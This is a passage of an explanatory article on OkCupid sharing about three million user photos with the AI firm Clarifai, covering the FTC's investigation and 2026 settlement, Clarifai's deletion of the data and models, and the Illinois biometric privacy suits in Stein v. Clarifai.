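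That promise was in the site's privacy policy. OkCupid told users that it might share personal information with service providers, business partners and other companies in its corporate family, or to meet legal obligations such as a subpoena. In any other case, it would tell them first and let them opt out. Clarifai did no work for OkCupid, did not belong to Match and had no subpoena. "Business partner" is the vaguest category, but the founders' personal investments in Clarifai did not make it OkCupid's partner. OkCupid did not tell users about the sharing or let them opt out.

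Dating profiles are unusually good training data. People post several pictures of themselves taken on different occasions, which triplets require. Stein, for example, had uploaded about five. People also fill in details such as their age and sex, which could serve as ready-made labels for a demographic model.

It is less clear which kind of model the OkCupid photos suited. The FTC writes of "millions" of users and nearly three million photos, which would mean fewer than two photos per user on average. Many people would then have had only one, enough for demographic estimation but not for a triplet. The FTC may be using "millions" loosely, though, and it does not describe what Clarifai did with the photos. Stein alleges that Clarifai made face templates from them and used these to train the recognition software it sold. Reuters also reports that Clarifai used the photos to train facial recognition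 models, but people often use that term for demographic software too.

### Disclosure and denials

The transfer became public on 13 July 2019, when the New York Times published an article by Cade Metz about the photo collections used to develop face recognition. According to Stein's complaint, the article revealed that Clarifai had built a face database from OkCupid profiles. Zeiler also told the Times that a large social media company, which he did not name, had agreed to let Clarifai train on its users' images.

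The FTC alleges that executives at Match and Humor Rainbow heard about the article in advance and prepared a statement that obscured what had happened. *Your 2014 OkCupid Profile Might Be Powering Facial Recognition Tech Used by Police* (LaFave, 2026) quotes OkCupid as saying it "did not enter into any commercial agreement" with Clarifai. By the FTC's account, this is literally true, because there was no contract or payment. But users wanted to know whether Clarifai had their photos, and the lack of a contract made the transfer worse for them because nothing limited how Clarifai could use the photos.

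OkCupid's replies to users were more clearly misleading, if the FTC is right about the transfer. When users asked about Clarifai, OkCupid told them that any suggestion it had released their information was false.

### The fight over documents

The FTC opened an investigation after the article. It first demanded documents on 19 March 2020, according to Match Group (2026). The civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, covered both the 2014 transfer and the 2019 statements. Match handed over some documents but withheld 136, according to Biometric Update's *Match.com wants FTC court proceedings over users biometric data privacy kept quiet*. Match argued that these were confidential communications with lawyers or material prepared for litigation.

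On 26 May 2022 the FTC asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the demand. Biometric Update's *A biometric data privacy win in court* quotes the FTC as saying that Match had held back "nearly every responsive internal communication". A week later Match filed an emergency motion to seal the case and asked to litigate under a pseudonym. It also sought to question the FTC about the agency's motives. Mealey's *Match Group's Discovery, Seal Motions Denied In FTC Enforcement Action* (2023) reported that a magistrate judge refused to seal the case or allow the questioning.

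On 20 June 2025, more than three years after the FTC filed its request for the documents, the court granted it in part and denied it in part. The FTC's press release calls this "successful" enforcement, though Match evidently did not have to hand over everything. The release also accuses the companies of trying to obstruct the investigation, but the FTC's court complaint alleges only that they concealed and denied the transfer. A company may claim legal privilege until a judge rejects the claim, so a partial defeat on that point is not good evidence of obstruction.

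In August 2025 Match Group was still telling investors that it had strong defences and would fight vigorously. In February 2026 it agreed in principle to settle.

### The settlement

The FTC's two commissioners both voted for the settlement, and on 30 March 2026 the agency filed it with the complaint in a federal court in Dallas. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars Humor Rainbow and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting what personal data they collect, share or delete, why they do so, or how their privacy controls work.

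For ten years, the companies must also give copies of the order to their directors and to the managers responsible for privacy statements, report relevant changes in their structure, and keep records of privacy complaints. The ban on misrepresentation is "permanent" in the order's wording, but the whole order expires 20 years after the judge enters it. Press accounts of a permanent ban, a decade of reporting or a 20-year order therefore all refer to the same document.

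The order covers only OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it, so it doesn't apply to Match's other apps, such as Tinder and Hinge. It bans misleading users about sharing but doesn't ban sharing itself, so OkCupid could give photos to an AI company again without violating the order if its privacy policy accurately said so.

The judge's signature line is blank in the filed copy, and the order has no legal force without a signature. Match Group described the settlement as awaiting final approval in its quarterly report of 5 May 2026, so the 20 years had not begun by then. A judge may have signed the order since.

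Much of the criticism was about the companies paying nothing. The OkCupid terms look lenient next to the $14 million Match had agreed to pay in June 2025 to settle another FTC case, over Match.com's guarantees, cancellations and billing disputes. However, the FTC's power to seek money depends on which law a company has broken, and Reuters reports that the agency had no authority to issue penalties for the violations alleged here.

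The other omissions are harder to explain this way. The order does not require OkCupid to tell the affected users or run a privacy programme. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement*, a law firm's analysis, notes that many earlier FTC privacy orders imposed such duties. The order also does not require anyone to delete the photos. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing or make it a defendant. Clarifai had made no promises to OkCupid's users, and the case rested on the promises OkCupid had made to them.

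### The deletion

Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026, eight days after the filing, that it had deleted the data. Reuters saw the document. On 16 April the company told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared any of it with others. Only her office has made the 16 April statement public.

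Trahan called the confirmation "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should never have settled for less. FTC spokesman Joe Simonson replied that the issue was "completely baseless" and that Democrats had manufactured it. His quoted reply does not address the lack of a deletion requirement. That is the strongest part of her criticism, since Clarifai certified the deletion within days.

The statement about models matters more than the one about photos, because a trained network recognises faces just as well after the photos are deleted. Each photo used in training slightly changes many of the numbers that make up the network. No particular group of those numbers holds one person's contribution, so the surest way to remove it is to discard the model and train a new one without that person's photos.

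Even deleting a model may not remove everything derived from its training data. Engineers often build new models from old ones, as Zeiler and Fergus did with their ImageNet network. If Clarifai did this with a model trained on OkCupid photos, the newer model would retain some of what the old one had learned. According to Trahan's office, Clarifai's phrase was "any models trained on the data", which may or may not include these newer models.

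Customers may also have copies of the face models. Zeiler wrote in 2018 that Clarifai's government customers did not use its infrastructure, so any face models they had presumably ran on their own computers and would not be affected by a deletion at Clarifai. The company's assurance about third parties covers the data but does not mention models.

Clarifai did not respond when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted and how long it had used them. It also has not named the products involved, so customers who bought its face software after 2014 cannot tell whether Clarifai used OkCupid users' photos to train it.

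## What happened in Stein v. Clarifai?

Jordan Stein sued Clarifai twice under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), first in Illinois in 2020 and then in Delaware in 2022. A federal judge dismissed the first suit because Clarifai had too little to do with Illinois, without deciding whether the company had broken BIPA. The second suit has no publicly reported outcome. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of breaking the law.

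### What BIPA requires

Illinois passed BIPA in 2008. A few months earlier, Pay by Touch, which supplied biometric scanners to shops across the state, had gone bankrupt. Legislators worried that customers' scans might be sold with its other assets, and a person can't replace a face the way they can replace a stolen social security number.

Stein relied on three parts of section 15 of the act:

- **15(a), retention:** A company that holds biometric data must publish a policy on how long it keeps the data and how it destroys it. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15*, the deadline for destruction is when the original purpose is satisfied or three years after the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first.
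- **15(b), consent:** Before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must also get written consent.
- **15(c), profit:** The company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.

The act covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs and demographic data, according to the definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0769*, which amended it in 2024. Receiving three million OkCupid photos was therefore not a violation in itself. Stein's case depended on what Clarifai did with the photos, above all whether it made face templates from them. Clarifai would have had a better defence if it had used them only to train its demographic model, but a court would still have had to consider whether that model scanned the geometry of each face.

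Individuals can sue under BIPA without proving they lost money. A successful plaintiff may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if larger, plus legal fees.

### Stein's complaint

Stein filed her complaint in the Cook County Circuit Court in Chicago on 13 February 2020. She had joined OkCupid in 2013 and uploaded her photos from devices in Illinois. She alleged that Clarifai had made a template of her face and profited from it without telling her or asking for her consent, and that it had no public retention policy when it collected the data.

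Stein made one claim under each of the three parts of section 15 and a fourth for unjust enrichment, a general legal claim that a defendant has unfairly kept a benefit at someone else's expense. She sought damages and wanted Clarifai to destroy the templates and give up all the profits it had made from them. She proposed to represent every Illinois resident whose face scans Clarifai had obtained in the five years before she sued.

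Stein's evidence that Clarifai had her photos was indirect. She reasoned that they must have been included because her account was active when Clarifai obtained the pictures. This would follow if Clarifai had received every user's photos, but the FTC's later figure of nearly three million photos does not establish that it did.

### How much was at stake

The complaint alleged that more than 60,000 OkCupid users in Illinois were affected, but did not explain where the figure came from. It is at least plausible, since Illinois has about 4% of the US population, and 4% of three million photos is 120,000, or two per affected user.

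BIPA awards damages for each violation, so the damages Clarifai faced depended on how a court counted violations. The table's figures are for 60,000 people, and the last row assumes that each had five photos, as Stein did.

| Way of counting | At $1,000 each | At $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One violation per person | $60 million | $300 million |
| One per person under each of 15(a), (b) and (c) | $180 million | $900 million |
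| One per photo scanned | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

For a time, the law favoured something like the last row, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Cothron v. White Castle* that a new claim arises with every scan. The legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the statute so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person by the same method commits one violation of 15(b), for which that person can recover once. On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois held in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that this limit also applies to suits already pending when the amendment passed, according to Canter's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that Illinois's own appellate courts had not yet ruled on this and could disagree.

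The first row is therefore the best guide under current law. The second is still arguable, because the amendment limits repeat claims under 15(b) and under 15(d), which covers disclosure, but does not mention 15(a) or 15(c). Judges also have discretion to award less than any of these sums.

### Clarifai's four arguments

The case moved to the federal court in Chicago on 23 March 2020, and Clarifai asked Judge Sara Ellis to dismiss it on four grounds:

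1. The court had no personal jurisdiction, meaning no power over Clarifai as a defendant.
2. BIPA does not apply to conduct outside Illinois.
3. Applying BIPA to Clarifai would violate the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state can burden business in other states.
4. The unjust enrichment claim merely duplicated the BIPA claims.

Clarifai did not deny in these arguments that it had made face templates from OkCupid photos. At this stage, a defendant usually argues that the suit should fail even if the plaintiff's allegations are true.

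### Judge Ellis's ruling

Judge Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled in *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc.* on 16 March 2021, and based her decision on the first argument alone. She began with the two kinds of personal jurisdiction. A court with general jurisdiction can hear any claim against a company, but a company is normally subject to it only where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Clarifai was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in New York, and Stein did not argue that Illinois had general jurisdiction.

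Stein needed specific jurisdiction, which depends on the conduct behind the suit. She had to show that Clarifai acted intentionally, aimed its conduct at Illinois, and knew the injury would be felt there. Clarifai's own actions also had to create the connection to Illinois. It was not enough that Stein lived there or that Clarifai dealt with someone who was there.

The judge had allowed both sides to gather evidence on this question. She resolved conflicts in the evidence in Stein's favour but accepted any sworn statement from Clarifai that Stein had not rebutted. Zeiler stated that the company had no offices, employees or property in Illinois and did not aim its marketing there.

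Stein's first link to Illinois was Corazon, the Chicago venture capital fund that she said had supplied the photos. Corazon had invested in Clarifai, and Zeiler had emailed Krohn, one of its principals, to ask for the data. But the evidence showed that Krohn had sent the data from his personal email account. Stein offered nothing to suggest that he was acting for Corazon or had any connection with Illinois, and Clarifai said he lived in New York or New Jersey. Corazon's investment may explain why Krohn was willing to help, but the lawsuit was about photos and templates, not the investment.

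Stein had also failed to rebut Clarifai's statements that it did not train its technology in Illinois and did not know where the OkCupid users lived. The second statement now looks doubtful, because the FTC alleges that Clarifai received users' locations with the photos, which would have let it look up who lived in Illinois. Disproving that statement might still not have been enough, because Stein also had to show that Clarifai had targeted Illinois, and a company that takes photos of users from everywhere is not targeting any one state. Judge Ellis cited an earlier ruling in Facebook's favour based on the same reasoning.

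**Seven cents.** Stein's other link was Clarifai's sales. Since May 2018, two customers in Illinois had used the demographic model as many as 58 times. The ruling gives the price as "$1.20 per $1,000 operations", but the second dollar sign is evidently a slip, since the sum works only for 1,000 operations:

58 × $1.20 ÷ 1,000 = $0.0696, or about seven cents

At that price, these can only have been 58 individual uses of one model, although the ruling at one point describes them as sales of "fifty-eight demographic models", which sounds like a much bigger business.

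Judge Ellis held that so few sales did not show that Clarifai had targeted Illinois. They showed only that it had a website that people in Illinois could use, as they can almost any website. She compared the case with several earlier ones:

| Case | Defendant's dealings with Illinois | Jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|
| *Illinois v. Hemi* | Sold 300 packs of cigarettes to one resident | yes |
| *Curry v. Revolution Labs* | Sold to 767 customers | yes |
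| *Mutnick v. Clearview AI* | Sold to Illinois entities and negotiated a contract with a state official | yes |
| *be2 v. Ivanov* | Had 20 residents with accounts on its website | no |
| *Stein v. Clarifai* | Had two customers who used a model 58 times | no |

Stein relied on *Hemi*, her best precedent because the seller in that case had only one known customer in Illinois. But Hemi had deliberately refused to sell to residents of some other states, so it had chosen to sell in Illinois. Clearview AI, which sells a face recognition database of photos it collected from the web, had pitched accounts to the Illinois Secretary of State. Stein had no evidence that Clarifai had done anything comparable.

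Judge Ellis dismissed the claims without prejudice, which left Stein free to sue again in a court that had jurisdiction. She did not rule on Clarifai's other three arguments or on whether the company had violated BIPA. Her opinion states that Clarifai used Stein's photos in its database, but this is not a finding of fact, because a judge assumes a plaintiff's unrebutted allegations are true at this stage.

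### The Delaware suit

Stein sued again on 10 March 2022, six days short of a year after the dismissal, this time in federal court in Delaware. Clarifai is incorporated there, so it could not make the same objection. Law360's *Stein v. Clarifai, Inc* (2022) lists the case as number 1:22-cv-00314, before Judge Maryellen Noreika.

The allegations were largely the same, but Stein added that she had identified herself on OkCupid as a Chicago resident, according to Top Class Actions' *OKCupid User Class Action Alleges Clarifai Unlawfully Collects, Stores Biometric Data*. This would help counter Clarifai's claim that it did not know where users lived, if Clarifai had received that part of her profile.

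No public report of the outcome has turned up. Law360's case page does not show one, and *Class Action Claims Clarifai 'Harvested,' Built Database of OKCupid Users' Profile Pictures*, a case summary last updated in July 2024, ends with the Illinois dismissal and does not mention Delaware. The court's docket, available through the federal courts' paid records system, should show what happened. A settlement for the whole class seems unlikely because it would have required court approval and notice to thousands of people. Stein could have settled individually or dropped the case with much less publicity.

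### Does BIPA reach training outside Illinois?

Suing in Delaware solved the jurisdiction problem, but Clarifai could still argue that BIPA did not apply. Illinois courts apply the act only to events that occur "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Stein lived and uploaded her photos there, but almost everything else she complained about seems to have happened elsewhere. The facts on which she lost before Judge Ellis would have helped Clarifai with this argument too.

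The closest comparisons are suits over Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM made from images on the photo-sharing site Flickr. IBM added measurements of facial features and gave the dataset to researchers to help reduce bias in face recognition. Illinois residents whose photos were in it sued several companies in 2020. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the suits against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement, while Microsoft, Amazon and Google won at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence and decides whether a trial is needed.

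Judges in these cases refused to dismiss the claims at the outset as based on conduct outside Illinois. They first wanted evidence, including where employees had downloaded and reviewed the data. Once they had it, they found too little connection with Illinois. The Microsoft court said that even storing the dataset on a server in Illinois would not have been enough.

Stein alleged that Clarifai had made the face templates itself and built a product with them. In the Microsoft and Amazon cases, IBM had produced the facial measurements, and the courts found that neither company had used the dataset to train or improve its face recognition products, which also defeated the claims for unjust enrichment. If Stein could prove her allegations, her claim that Clarifai had profited from her face would have been much stronger than the claims against Microsoft and Amazon, but that proof would not have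 shown that the scanning happened in Illinois.

Clearview raised the same defence in a class action over its database, arguing that it had collected the photos and built the database in New York, and that Illinois residents made up only a small part of it. The judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview* (2022), partly because Clearview allegedly had contracts with hundreds of public and private bodies in Illinois. She also rejected, for now, the Commerce Clause argument that Clarifai had made in Stein's first case.

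Clearview then settled. In November 2023, Dissent reposted news of an agreement in principle, before the terms were public (*Long-running Clearview AI class action biometric privacy case settles*, 2023). In March 2025, a judge approved the final terms, which gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview instead of an immediate cash payment. In a separate case brought by the ACLU, Clearview had already agreed in 2022 to stop offering its database to most private companies nationwide and to stay out of the Illinois market for five years (DAIL, *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*, 2021).

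Stein could probably have survived a motion to dismiss in Delaware, since the judges in both sets of cases wanted to see evidence before deciding where the conduct took place. Summary judgment would have been harder for her, because Clarifai had only two known Illinois customers for the model at issue and apparently did its training outside Illinois.

### The class period

The dates were also a problem for Stein. Both suits covered events from 13 February 2015 onward, five years before she first sued. According to the FTC, Clarifai received the photos in September 2014, five months before that period began.

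That does not necessarily exclude everyone, because BIPA covers face scans, not photographs, so the relevant date is when Clarifai made the templates. If it scanned all the photos in the autumn of 2014 and never again, the class in the first suit might have had no members. But Clarifai might well have still been scanning them in 2015 to improve its software, and those later scans would fall within the period. Under *Cothron*, each scan is a new violation, which helps Stein. The 2024 amendment limits how much a person can recover for repeated scans, but it does not clearly change when a claim arises.

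The Delaware suit also reduced the problem by defining the class more broadly. According to Top Class Actions, the class included people whose face data Clarifai had used or profited from since February 2015, even if it had collected the data earlier. Clarifai was still selling face recognition then, so this version of the suit depended less on the date of the first scan. Stein would still have had to show that the products Clarifai sold were developed partly with the OkCupid photos.

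Anyone bringing a similar claim today could use evidence that Stein lacked in 2021, including the FTC's allegation about location data. But Clarifai has since certified that it deleted the photos, so it may be harder for any one user to prove that theirs were among them.
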